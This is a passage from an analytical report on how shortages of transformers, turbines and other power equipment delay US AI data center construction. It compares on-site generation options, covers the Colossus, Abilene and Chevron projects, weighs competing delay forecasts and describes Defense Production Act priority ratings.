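| Piston engines | 3–20 MW | 15–24 months | $1,700–2,000 | 42–50% | CO2, nitrogen oxides, unburned methane | Engine factories |
| Fuel cells | 0.3 MW | Weeks to install once delivered | $3,000–4,000 | 49–57% | CO2, very little else | One main maker |
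| Solar with batteries | Any | 1–2 years to build | About $8,400 per kW of constant load (illustration below) | – | None | Land, transformers |

Small industrial turbines run cooler than power station turbines and have simpler parts, which makes them cheaper to maintain but less efficient. Orders for turbines under 20 MW reached a record in 2025, according to POWER Magazine. Solar Turbines, a Caterpillar subsidiary and one of the main makers, built only about 600 MW a year between 2020 and 2024. Caterpillar plans to raise its turbine output two and a half times by 2030. Even then, a few one-gigawatt campuses could use a whole year's production.

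Some of these turbines are mounted on trailers, and developers can rent them from companies that already own them. Renting is the quickest option in the table because the developer doesn't have to wait for a factory to build a turbine, but each rental leaves fewer turbines for other customers.

An aeroderivative turbine, which is a converted jet engine, can go from cold to full power in five to ten minutes, compared with about 20 for an industrial turbine. The faster start makes aeroderivatives better backup once the data center is connected to the grid. Pandey and colleagues say crews can usually install one in two to four weeks. GE Vernova gives a figure of about six months, which presumably includes foundations, fuel lines and testing. The trade publication pv magazine reports that some developers buy refurbished aircraft engines. Crusoe has ordered 1.2 GW of turbines from Boom Supersonic,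 an aircraft company that aims to build 2 GW a year by the end of 2028.

Piston engines work like car engines but can be more than 14 meters long. They lose less output than turbines in hot weather, stay efficient at partial load and need far fewer exotic alloys. However, a large data center needs many of them, which means more maintenance. In November 2026, Texas gave the power supplier VoltaGrid a permit for 620 gas engines totaling 2,582 MW at an OpenAI campus in Shackelford County (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*). If every engine ran constantly and needed service every 2,000 hours, technicians would do about 52 services a week.

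Engine makers are also getting busier. Circe Energy (2026), a Texas developer, ordered about 2 GW of gas generation through Cummins for delivery from 2026 to 2030. High-speed gas engines are similar to the diesel engines in standby generators, which already have lead times of about two years. Wärtsilä, which makes larger engines for ships and power plants, is expanding only gradually because it wants to see whether data center demand lasts.

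A fuel cell makes electricity from natural gas without burning it. Oxygen ions pass through a hot ceramic layer and combine with hydrogen from the methane, producing electricity, water and carbon dioxide. Bloom Energy, the main supplier, said it could be producing 2 GW of fuel cells a year by the end of 2026. *SpaceX Seeks Texas Air Permit for Fuel Cells* (Walton, 2026) reports that SpaceX has applied for an air permit for 4 GW of Bloom's cells at a planned Texas data center. Plans for an OpenAI campus in New Mexico call for 2.45 GW. These two projects alone would take more than three years of production at Bloom's target rate. The cells also wear out after five or six years, so a fleet that size would eventually need over 1 GW of replacements a year.

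Solar panels and batteries avoid the turbine queue and the need for a gas pipeline, but running a data center on them alone takes a lot of equipment. A campus that needs a constant 500 MW would require at least 2,000 MW of panels if they average 25 percent of their rated output, plus about 8,000 megawatt-hours of batteries to get through 16 hours of darkness and weak sun. At assumed prices of $1,100 per kilowatt for panels and $250 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, this equipment would cost $4.2 billion. The panels would cover roughly 12,000 acres, and the campus would still run short of power after several cloudy days.

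Developers therefore tend to combine solar with something else. Google and the energy developer Intersect are building a data center in the Texas Panhandle with more than 1 GW of wind, solar, storage and gas (Patel, 2026, *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center and Generation Complex in Texas Panhandle*).

Developers often take whatever equipment can arrive first. Meta and the pipeline company Williams are building a plant in Ohio to supply 200 MW, using 30 turbines and engines of four models. Mixed fleets are harder to maintain because each model needs its own parts and service schedule.

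### Why on-site power needs spare units

The US grid has supplied power about 99.93 percent of the time over the past decade, partly because it draws on thousands of generators. A campus with its own plant has only a few, and each has to stop sometimes for repairs or maintenance. Vendors commonly recommend enough spare capacity to cover one unit failing while another is out for service.

Suppose a campus needs 500 MW. Ten 50 MW machines can carry the load, and two more in reserve bring the plant to 600 MW. With 500 MW machines, the campus needs two, totaling 1,000 MW, to still carry the load with one out of service. If each machine is available 95 percent of the time and failures are independent, the two plants compare as follows.

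*Illustration: two ways to supply a constant 500 MW*

| | Twelve 50 MW units | Two 500 MW units |
|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | 600 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Capacity beyond the load | 20% | 100% |
| Hours a year with too little power | 171 | 22 |
| Most common shortfall | 50 MW | 500 MW |
| Share of yearly energy not supplied | 0.22% | 0.25% |

The plant with small machines falls short of demand more often, but usually by only a tenth of the load, which an operator can handle by slowing some of the computing for a few hours. When both large machines fail, the whole campus loses power. The two plants fail to supply about the same amount of energy, although the one with large machines has two-thirds more capacity. A thirteenth small machine would cut the unsupplied energy to about 0.03 percent, which is better than the grid's average.

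Real plants need a bigger margin where summers are hot, because turbines produce less in warm air. A break in the gas pipeline also stops every machine at once, so failures aren't fully independent.

Another problem with AI training is that thousands of chips start and stop work together, so the load can jump by many megawatts in less than a second. A small power plant has little spinning mass to absorb the change, so developers add batteries, flywheels or synchronous condensers (large spinning machines that steady the voltage). For short-term training jobs, a developer may decide that occasional outages are cheaper than more spare equipment.

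### xAI's turbines near Memphis

Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, got power quickly by renting gas turbines. Its first Colossus data center in Memphis could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024, so the company installed 422 MW of turbines, according to Works in Progress. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports that xAI ran up to 35 turbines there, then later removed 20 and got permits for the other 15.

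Colossus 2 opened in January 2026. Its turbines are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators let portable equipment run for up to a year without an air permit. By July, the regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines, and the plant's capacity was about 1,775 MW, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*.

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, had connected Colossus 2 to its grid by December 1, 2026, about 11 months after the data center opened. According to *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026), Musk says the connection will provide almost a gigawatt, but the utility has not confirmed that. SpaceX reportedly agreed in July to remove the 69 temporary turbines within a year. It also has a permit for 41 permanent turbines totaling 1.2 GW, and Mississippi regulators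 upheld that permit in November.

The NAACP, a civil rights group, sued in April, arguing that the Southaven plant needed permits before it was built. On October 30, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and rejected xAI's argument that turbines on trailers are exempt as "mobile sources", according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). The court has not decided whether xAI broke the law. The federal government, which supports the company, asked on November 30 for permission to appeal. If the ruling stands and other courts follow it, rented turbines will lose much of their speed advantage wherever permits are slow.

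### The Stargate site at Abilene

Crusoe applied for a permit to build a 360 MW gas plant at Abilene about five months before OpenAI announced its Stargate program in January 2025, and Texas approved the permit in six days. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Crusoe ordered ten turbines in December 2024 and 19 more, totaling over a gigawatt, in June 2025. Pandey and colleagues describe the Abilene fleet as five converted jet engines and five industrial turbines. The fleet is rated at 360 MW, so the lower figures of 300 and 340 MW in other reports may allow for heat or idle units.

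Part of the campus fell behind schedule despite the gas plant. Crusoe planned to finish the third and fourth buildings in March 2026, but they still weren't online in June. Power and cooling problems also shut the site down for days at a time during its first winter. The computing load, 824 MW by November, is more than twice what the gas plant can supply, so most of the campus must depend on the grid.

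Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, passed 1 GW about two years after construction began in the spring of 2024, without a new power plant or high-voltage line, according to Cleanview's *Eight New Gas Plants Will Power Amazon's Next Wave of Data Centers*. It used grid capacity left over from the coal era. Few sites have that much spare capacity, and Amazon now plans to use gas plants elsewhere.

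### Chevron's early order

Chevron got large turbines sooner by joining the queue before it had a customer. On January 28, 2025, Chevron and the investment firm Engine No. 1 announced that they had reserved slots for seven turbines of GE Vernova's largest class, according to Rigzone's *Chevron Wins 20-Year Contract to Power Microsoft Data Center* (2026). Microsoft signed a 20-year contract for the power almost 17 months later, on June 22, 2026. The 2.67 GW plant, near Pecos in West Texas, will also have smaller machines from Solar Turbines.

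Chevron expects the plant to start producing power in 2028, about three years after it announced the turbine reservation. A customer ordering the same turbines in mid-2026 would probably not receive them until 2031. The Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft and Chevron sign 20-year power deal for Texas data center* (2026) reports that people familiar with the project put its cost at about $7 billion. That is roughly $2,600 per kilowatt. Chevron says it will make its final investment decision by the end of 2026. State commissioners are due to vote on December 16 on requests for a hearing to contest the plant.

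### Cutting demand at peak times

A data center can also avoid part of the wait by agreeing to use less grid power when supplies are tight. If it cuts its use during the few peak hours, it can draw on capacity that sits idle the rest of the year.

The best-known estimate comes from Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025). They compared demand in each large US grid region with its past peaks, and found room for 76 GW of new load if the new customers gave up 0.25 percent of their yearly energy, or 98 GW if they gave up 0.5 percent. For a data center that runs constantly, 0.25 percent equals 22 hours at full load, though in practice the cuts would be partial and spread over more hours.

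If a gigawatt of computing brings in $10 billion to $12 billion a year, the lost computing would cost at most $25 million to $30 million. Connecting six months earlier would bring in at least $5 billion. The operator can also keep computing during a cut by using batteries or its former bridge plant. But the Duke estimate mainly measures spare generating capacity. It doesn't show that the lines and substations near a particular site can carry the power, so some flexible campuses will still have to wait for upgrades.

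Software can temporarily cut part of a data center's power use. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the company Emerald AI lowered the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25 percent for three hours, slowing less urgent jobs first. A large campus has hundreds of thousands of chips and may be running a single training job, and it is harder to slow only part of one job.

Grid rules are starting to require flexibility from large loads. A 2025 Texas law requires loads of 75 MW or more that connect from 2026 on to be able to shut off during grid emergencies. In January 2026, PJM's board backed a plan to cut power early to new large loads that don't bring their own supply. These rules protect other customers, but they speed up a connection only if the grid operator also lets the data center connect before grid upgrades are finished.

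Batteries could make that easier. Crusoe and ON.energy (2026) plan to install 5 GW of battery systems at several campuses in 2026 and 2027. The batteries sit between the grid and the buildings, absorb swings in the load, and can supply a campus during peak hours. The companies have not said how many hours the batteries can run on a charge or whether any utility has offered an earlier connection in return.

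### What developers still have to order

On-site power can eliminate the need for some of the largest transformers. A 50 MW generator typically produces electricity at 13.8 kV, so a plant beside the buildings can feed their medium-voltage switchgear without a 345 kV substation. Larger campuses may need to raise the voltage to move power between buildings, and big turbines like Chevron's need step-up transformers. The buildings still need all of their own transformers and low-voltage switchgear.

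Small machines also require more switchgear. A plant with 620 engines needs hundreds of main breakers, compared with two for a plant with two large generators. A developer that later connects to the grid must also buy a substation. Amazon plans to start off the grid at its GW Ranch campus in West Texas and switch to grid power when it can, according to Thomas (2026), in *Scoop*. This postpones the need for large transformers and gives Amazon time to order them.

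Gas plants also need pipelines and air permits. In March 2026, New Mexico's land office blocked a pipeline for the OpenAI campus where fuel cells are planned. In New Jersey, a developer secured 400 MW of engines for a data center serving Microsoft, but by mid-2026 it had repeatedly failed to get an air permit. Texas has been much more willing to issue permits, and had approved about 26 GW of on-site gas power by November. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised to pause new permits after she takes office in January, though she says she can't stop projects that already have them.

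### Pollution, gas supply and cost

Gas turbines and engines emit nitrogen oxides, which form smog and can worsen asthma. Permanent plants usually have catalytic equipment that removes most of these gases, and BIC Magazine's *Chevron signs 20-year power agreement with Microsoft* reports that Chevron's plant will have it too. The NAACP has made a legal allegation that the Southaven plant could emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, a figure for potential rather than measured emissions. Gaffney describes residents near the plant who hear a constant drone inside their homes despite a $7 million sound wall.

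Carbon dioxide is harder to remove. The Texas permit for GW Ranch allows its 7.65 GW of turbines to emit 33 million tons a year. If they emitted that much, GW Ranch would be the largest single source of carbon dioxide in the country.

A gigawatt of simple-cycle turbines burns a little over 0.2 billion cubic feet of gas a day. If all 100 GW of announced plants ran at full power, they would use about a fifth of current US gas production. Actual use would be much lower because many of the plants are speculative and the rest include spare machines. West Texas has more gas than its pipelines can carry, which helps explain why many developers are building there. Elsewhere, a new plant may have to wait for a pipeline and compete with homes for fuel in winter.

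On-site power usually costs more than grid power because it requires spare units and is less efficient. With gas at $4 per million British thermal units, a 38 percent efficient plant uses about $13 more fuel per megawatt-hour than a 60 percent efficient combined-cycle plant. For a gigawatt data center, the extra fuel costs nearly $120 million a year, or about 1 percent of computing revenue. That expense is unlikely to stop an AI developer.

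Gas generators explain only part of the high cost of building at Abilene. Crusoe's chief executive has said its data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt including gas plants, while Cleanview puts a typical building without chips at $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt. At $2,000 per kilowatt, even 1.6 GW of generators for each gigawatt of load would cost $3.2 billion, less than half the difference. The rest must have other causes, perhaps including the rush to build.

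## How much equipment shortages delay AI computing capacity

On-site power lets many developers open a data center before the grid can supply it, so a late transformer doesn't always delay computing capacity. Estimates of the overall delay differ widely. In early 2026, news outlets reported that up to half of that year's US data centers would open late or not at all. In June, the research firm SemiAnalysis replied that its forecast for the year had hardly changed. The industry is probably a few months behind its plans, and equipment shortages explain only part of that delay.

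### The claim that half of 2026's projects would slip

Wang (2026), in *Data center outlook*, concluded that a delay of 30 to 50 percent of the data center capacity scheduled for 2026 "wouldn't be surprising". The figures come from Sightline Climate, a market intelligence firm whose database covers 777 data centers of more than 50 MW announced since 2024, totaling 190 GW. Developers had scheduled at least 16 GW of this, in roughly 140 projects, to open in 2026, but only about 5 GW was under construction in February. Sightline saw no construction progress on the other 11 GW, although a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. In 2025, 26 percent of expected capacity slipped, and developers pushed back another 10 percent of projects with little notice.

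The range of 30 to 50 percent is a judgment, not the output of a model. In February, Sightline saw no construction at sites that account for 11 GW of the planned capacity. If none of those sites opened, the shortfall would be 69 percent. A shortfall of 30 to 50 percent would mean that 8 to 11 GW opens in total, including 3 to 6 GW from those sites. That is impossible at normal building speeds unless some of them were already under construction and the database had missed it.

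News reports attribute two different totals to Sightline. The firm's press release gives 16 GW as the world total (Sightline Climate (2026)). The other total, roughly 12 GW for the United States, comes from an April 1 Bloomberg article that used Sightline's data. Latitude Media (2026) reports that most of the 5 GW under construction was in the United States, which is presumably why the same 5 GW appears with both totals. It is 31 percent of the world total, or about 42 percent of the American one.

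A later report, *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims, 2026), applies the 16 GW figure to the United States and adds cancellations, although Wang predicted only that the capacity would not be ready by the end of the year. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) attributes the same numbers to a firm called Currence. It was published in July but uses the February figures.

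Sightline's data for 2027 look similar. CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) cites 6.3 GW under construction out of 21.5 GW announced, and Sims gives less than 10 GW out of more than 25 GW. The figures may again differ because one set covers the United States and the other covers the world.

In June, SemiAnalysis, which sells a competing forecast, published a rebuttal titled *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026). It uses satellite images to argue that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW, and it argues that most of the "delayed" capacity was never realistic. For example, Data City, a 5 GW campus in Texas, was supposed to open its first 300 MW in 2026, but its developer's website offered little beyond a contact button and satellite images showed no work on the site. Another Texas developer, CloudBurst,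 planned to open 50 MW in 2026, but some trackers counted its whole 1.2 GW campus as due that year.

Over the previous six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its end-of-2026 forecast by about 1 percent for data centers that big cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5 percent for those that other developers build. A stable forecast can still be wrong, but the criticism of Sightline's database is consistent with the problem in Sightline's arithmetic.

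### What opened in 2026

Full-year counts will not exist until 2027. Some evidence comes from Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time in More* (2026), which dates the start of each US building from satellite images. In November, 65 GW of data centers were operating and 58 GW were under construction. Developers had started 38 GW in the previous 12 months, twice as much as in the 12 months before. Cleanview also reports that capacity under construction had doubled in a year, so it must have been about 29 GW a year earlier. The capacity that builders finished in between is then:

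finished = 29 + 38 − 58 = 9 GW

This is a small difference between large, rounded numbers, so the true figure could easily be several gigawatts higher or lower. The 58 GW under construction is about equal to everything developers started in the past two years (38 + 19 GW), which suggests that a typical building takes around two years, not 12 to 18 months, to go from foundation to full operation.

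*Estimates of data center capacity opening in a year*

| Source | Area | Period | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | World, large projects | 2025 | Nearly 6 GW |
| Sightline Climate | World, large projects | 2026, planned | At least 16 GW |
| Calculated from Wang's range | World, large projects | 2026, expected | 8–11 GW |
| SemiAnalysis | United States | 2026, forecast | 21 GW |
| Calculated from Cleanview | United States | Year to October 2026 | About 9 GW |

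The 2025 figure comes from Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). The SemiAnalysis forecast comes from *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026).

The calculation from Cleanview's data looks closer to Sightline's view than to SemiAnalysis's. But counts of new buildings probably miss a lot of AI capacity. Epoch AI estimated that AI data centers worldwide had reached about 30 GW by the last quarter of 2025. If that capacity doubled in a year, which is roughly the trend, about 15 GW was added in 2025, more than twice Sightline's total. Some of the chips must have gone into older buildings or sites the trackers don't cover. It is fairly safe to say that 2026 was a record year but fell well short of what developers had announced.

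Historically, only about 72 percent of data centers due within the next four quarters opened on time, according to Goldman Sachs, so the 26 percent that slipped in 2025 was close to the usual rate. The outlook seems to have worsened since. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Goldman predicted that only 50 to 60 percent of planned capacity would come online.

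### How much of the delay comes from equipment

Most data center capacity that never gets built has no equipment on order. At the end of 2025, developers had 241 GW of US data centers in the pipeline, but only a third of the projects were under active development, according to a Wood Mackenzie analyst quoted by Fortune (2026). Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying* says that by August 2026, projects totaling about 600 GW were still looking for power, and 183 GW had signed construction or supply agreements with utilities. It adds that projects usually get finished once they break ground.

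Delays often have several causes. The developer DataOne planned to build the first 50 MW of a New Jersey data center for the cloud company Nebius in four months. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that it took 10 or 11. Late deliveries from a few suppliers added two months, about a third of the delay, and most of the rest went into installing cooling and electrical systems after the shell was up. At Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, the causes included permits, bad weather and a redesign for new Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis also suspects that a transformer exploded.

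Oracle's New Mexico campus for OpenAI shows how an equipment problem can turn into a permit problem. Oracle first planned two gas plants, each designed to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter rules. State regulators found that the plants could emit as much as 521 and 388 tons. The application for one plant didn't specify the turbines because the choice depended on what was for sale. In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which emit far less. But the fuel cells need the same gas pipeline, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of its route. SemiAnalysis now expects first power in 2029 instead of 2027, a delay that a spare turbine would not shorten.

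The closest statistics on the causes of delay cover power plants in the PJM region, not data centers. Ontiveros and colleagues report that permitting accounted for 29 percent of the changes to project milestones between January 2023 and January 2026, and supply chains for 23 percent. Such counts can understate the role of equipment. The same article describes utilities that promise a data center 500 MW in 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because they can't get main transformers and high-voltage breakers any sooner. The developer would probably record this as a grid delay rather than an equipment delay.

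Some delays attributed to slow construction may also be due to late equipment. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) finds that slow construction, which includes shortages of both workers and parts, pushes nearly a third of the capacity it expects for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year.

A reasonable guess is that equipment shortages cause between a fifth and a third of the delay to serious projects. The evidence is thin and comes mainly from one regional survey of power plants and one data center in New Jersey.

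### Epoch AI's case that power is a weaker limit

In *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025), Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argue that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky (2026) restates their reasoning in another Epoch guide, *What you need to know about AI energy use*.

If current trends continue, US AI data centers could need 100 GW by 2030, compared with the 120 GW that all of American industry used on average in 2025. Ostrovsky still sees no sign that the country has lost the ability to build power plants, since real electricity prices barely changed during the two decades of flat demand.

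Electricity costs little compared with AI chips, so a company that can afford the chips can also afford to pay extra for power. It can buy gas turbines, which helped xAI open a 140 MW data center in 122 days, or solar panels and batteries. If Duke University's estimate of 76 GW is right, the grid could supply much of the rest to data centers that cut their use when demand is high. If a single site can't get enough power for a training run, the company can link several sites by fiber-optic cable.

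Events in 2026 support the argument that money can ease equipment shortages. Forges can't produce more turbine rotors this year at any price, but high prices have brought in other suppliers. Ontiveros and colleagues write that getting around the limits at GE Vernova and Siemens Energy "proved far easier than many had feared", thanks to makers of engines and fuel cells. They also report a surge in turbines for resale.

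Some buyers have also lowered their reliability standards. Many of Meta's AI data centers target 99 percent uptime, which allows about 88 hours of downtime a year. They have no backup generators, so they avoid the two-year wait for that equipment.

The argument is weaker where it depends on the grid. The 76 GW figure does not account for the limits of local lines and substations, and SemiAnalysis expects the grid's spare capacity to run out in 2027. It forecasts that the country will add less than 10 GW of gas plants in each of 2026 and 2027. Across all types of plant, it expects the capacity that grid operators can rely on at peak times to grow by a net of only about 15 GW a year, which must serve every kind of customer. It still expects yearly US data center additions to rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030, with well over half of new capacity from 2028 on running on its own power.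 SemiAnalysis is more pessimistic than Epoch about the grid but reaches a similar conclusion about computing.

If power had become a tighter limit, the most computing power at any one site should have grown more slowly. Epoch AI measures a site's computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to match it.

*Record computing capacity at a single site, from Epoch AI's observations*

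| Date | Site | H100 equivalents | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | – |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | 7.1 months |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | 7.2 months |

The pace did not change. Colossus 2 has since become the largest site, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But these sites belong to the companies most able to outbid everyone else, so they would be the last to be affected by a shortage. A record can also keep rising while many sites run late, because only one has to succeed. The test shows that power has not yet held back the leaders, but it may have held back smaller developers.

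### Turning missing gigawatts into lost months

A shortfall of 12 GW sounds large, but its effect depends on how fast capacity is growing. If planned capacity doubles every T months, the industry passes each level on the way up at a known time. Actual capacity matches the level that the plan reached some months earlier, and that gap is the delay:

delay ≈ T × log₂(planned capacity / actual capacity)

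Suppose the world has 30 GW of AI capacity and developers plan to bring it to 60 GW a year later. If 40 percent of the additions are late, the total is 48 GW, which is 12 GW short. At the planned rate of one doubling per year, the delay is 12 × log₂(60/48), or 3.9 months.

*Delay when capacity should grow from 30 to 60 GW in 12 months*

| Share of additions that slips | Capacity after a year | Delay |
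|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54 GW | 1.8 months |
| 30% | 51 GW | 2.8 months |
| 40% | 48 GW | 3.9 months |
| 50% | 45 GW | 5.0 months |

If equipment shortages cause a quarter of the slippage in the 40 percent case, a perfect supply of transformers and turbines would cut the share that slips to 30 percent and save about one month.

Power is an imperfect measure of computing because the delayed data centers would have held the newest, most efficient chips. Epoch AI estimates that AI hardware becomes about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. If each new gigawatt provides 1.4 times as much computing as an old one, the 40 percent slip in new capacity removes 23 percent of planned computing instead of 20 percent. But planned computing also doubles faster, in about 9.5 months, so the delay is 3.6 months, almost the same as the estimate based on power.

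Sightline's forecast gives a similar result. If 16 GW were added to a base of 30 GW, capacity would grow more slowly, doubling in about 19 months. If 30 to 50 percent of the 16 GW came online late, total capacity would be three to five months behind schedule.

The lag could stay constant or grow, depending on when the delayed capacity arrives. If it all arrives the following year, and 40 percent of that year's additions are also late, the industry stays 3.9 months behind. If factories can never support more than 60 percent growth a year, the lag grows to 7.7 months after two years and 11.6 after three. The steady growth of the largest sites fits a constant lag better. A growing lag is more plausible after 2027, when spare grid capacity runs short and most new campuses need their own power plants.

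### Chips, money and local opposition

AI computing capacity depends on chips as well as power equipment, and whichever is scarcer sets the limit. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Packaging lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, were a bottleneck from 2023, and memory has become another. Sims reports that AI data centers have diverted memory production from consumer technology, raising the price of devices such as PCs and game consoles. AI companies usually outbid other buyers, so much of the memory shortage falls on those buyers.

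In the United States, a shortage of powered buildings appears to limit AI computing capacity more than a shortage of chips. *CBRE* (Vincent, 2026), a summary of figures from the property broker CBRE, reports that vacancy in the main markets fell to 1.4 percent in the first half of 2026. If chips were the tighter limit, powered buildings should be empty. Tenants often sign leases years ahead, so low vacancy doesn't prove that every hall is full of working chips. But Latitude Media reported in July that the research firm BloombergNEF had also found chip production more than enough to meet demand. The Week's *Data centers* cites a Bloomberg columnist's warning that AI companies could end up with "too many chips and not enough operable server farms".

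Even if every transformer arrived on time, there would not be enough AI chips to fill all the data centers announced in the United States. Rystad Energy counts 300 GW of announced US capacity for 2027 to 2030. BloombergNEF estimated that chip sales could support at most 325 GW of new data center capacity worldwide between 2023 and 2033 if nothing else held it back, according to a forum summary titled *Latest BloombergNEF US data center capacity forecast*. Chip makers could probably supply the 121 GW of US capacity that Rystad expects to open.

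Financing has not yet been the main obstacle for the leading companies. In August, Epoch AI concluded in a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the company's growth. However, Epoch AI projected in June that capital spending at five of the largest technology companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

Local opposition has grown more in 2026 than any other limit. A Gallup poll cited by Business Report found that 71 percent of Americans would oppose an AI data center in their area. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues dismissed moratoriums as mostly affecting places with few projects. In Maine, for example, the legislature had passed a statewide ban that the governor vetoed, but developers planned less than 5 MW there. In July, New York imposed the first statewide moratorium. After the November elections, nine states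 had a governor or governor-elect who had promised or imposed a pause. Cleanview estimates that those states hold 41 percent of planned US capacity.

The near-term effect of the pauses looks modest because most of them exempt projects that are already approved. Rystad Energy estimates that a new pause in Texas lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 GW. If the pauses continued for another year, installed US capacity at the end of 2029 would be about 170 GW instead of 177 GW. At the growth rate Rystad expects, that is probably a delay of two or three months. Half of the capacity due in 2027 and 2028 is already under construction or has a roof.

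### China's opposite problem

China can add power plants quickly but can't get enough advanced chips. *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes usable computing as the smaller of what the power supply can run and what the chips can do. It describes the United States as limited by energy and China by computing. American export controls restrict China's access to the best chips and the machines that make them, and US estimates put Huawei's 2025 output at only a few hundred thousand AI chips.

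Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site. Because the record for data center computing capacity doubles every seven months, Horinger is about 27 months behind. If transformer shortages delayed American sites by a few months, the American lead would shrink but not disappear. China's surplus of power would matter much more if it solved its chip problem.

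### Equipment orders and AI forecasts

Some forecasters expect AI systems that match the best human experts in 2027 or 2028. Most large equipment ordered today will arrive after that.

*Arrival of equipment ordered in December 2026*

| Equipment | Lead time | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Standard switchgear | 40 weeks | September 2027 |
| Piston engines | 15–24 months | March–December 2028 |
| Smaller gas turbines | 18–36 months | June 2028–December 2029 |
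| Power transformer, US average | 128 weeks | May 2029 |
| Generator step-up transformer, US average | 144 weeks | September 2029 |
| Large gas turbine | 5 years or more | December 2031 or later |

These dates leave out installation, which can take another 18 months for a large turbine. A campus that needs a transformer at the end of 2027 had to order it around July 2025, and one that needs it at the end of 2028 had to order it by July 2026. Until the end of 2028, the supply of large equipment depends mostly on orders already placed. New orders can still add engines, small turbines and switchgear in 2028. A company can also buy another company's place in a queue, but this affects who gets the computing capacity more than how much is built.

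Published forecasts treat power differently. An Epoch AI paper projected in April 2025 that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, the paper projected that companies would find the chips and the money but might not find the power. That October, other Epoch researchers described how a company could spread a 10 GW training run across about a dozen sites. The newsletter article playing down the power problem followed in December. In July 2025, Anthropic called on the government to help provide the 50 GW or more that it estimated the US AI sector would need by 2028, a figure that doesn't predict whether the power will be available.

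The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, frames the race between countries in terms of chips. Its *Why America Wins* puts China's share of the world's computing at 15 percent and the leading American company's at 15 to 20 percent. A single national project uses two-thirds of China's share. A shortage of American power equipment would lower the American company's share only if it affected that company. The leading company is the most likely to get the equipment it needs, so a general shortage would probably hurt its American rivals more.

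Commercial forecasts already allow for delays, especially in later years. Rystad Energy's totals imply that about two-thirds of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 should open in those years, but only a quarter of the capacity planned for 2029 and 2030. BloombergNEF is more cautious, forecasting 118 GW of US data centers in 2030 even after raising that forecast by 52 percent in 2026. Cleanview counts 65 GW now operating and 58 GW under construction, or 123 GW in total. The two firms may define capacity differently, but if they don't, BloombergNEF's forecast would mean that some data centers now under construction will still be unfinished or without power in 2030.

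## The Defense Production Act and other emergency powers

Most large equipment ordered now will arrive in 2029 or later. To speed up data center construction before then, a government has to change who gets the equipment already in production. The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the US president do this. It also lets the government pay for new production and lets competing companies plan together. President Trump invoked the law for grid equipment in April 2026, but most of the money announced since then is for coal. None of the reported awards went to a maker of transformers, switchgear, turbines or electrical steel.

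Congress passed the act in 1950, soon after the Korean War began. Its seven titles included powers to seize property and to set prices and wages. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let four expire in 1953 and kept Titles I, III and VII.

### Title I: moving an order up the queue

By law, a supplier must fill a rated order before its other orders. Title I of the Defense Production Act lets federal agencies place rated orders, or authorize others to place them, to promote national defense. The legal definition of national defense includes energy production and construction, as well as the protection of critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A data center developer can't rate its own order.

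The Energy Department's rules for rated orders, the Energy Priorities and Allocations System, cover fuels and electricity. Manufactured goods such as transformers fall mainly under a similar system at the Commerce Department. Before a transformer order for a civilian energy project can be rated, the Energy Department must find that the equipment is critical and essential, and the Commerce Department must find that it is scarce and that the project could not reasonably go ahead without the rating. In both systems, a "DX" order takes priority over a "DO" order, and both take priority over unrated orders.

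Suppose an agency gives a utility's order for a 345 kV transformer a priority rating under the Defense Production Act. A factory that normally makes these transformers generally has to accept the order, and it can't charge more than it would for a comparable unrated one. It must also put the rating on its own orders for core steel, copper and bushings, so the priority passes down the supply chain. The law protects the factory from damages if other customers' transformers are late as a result.

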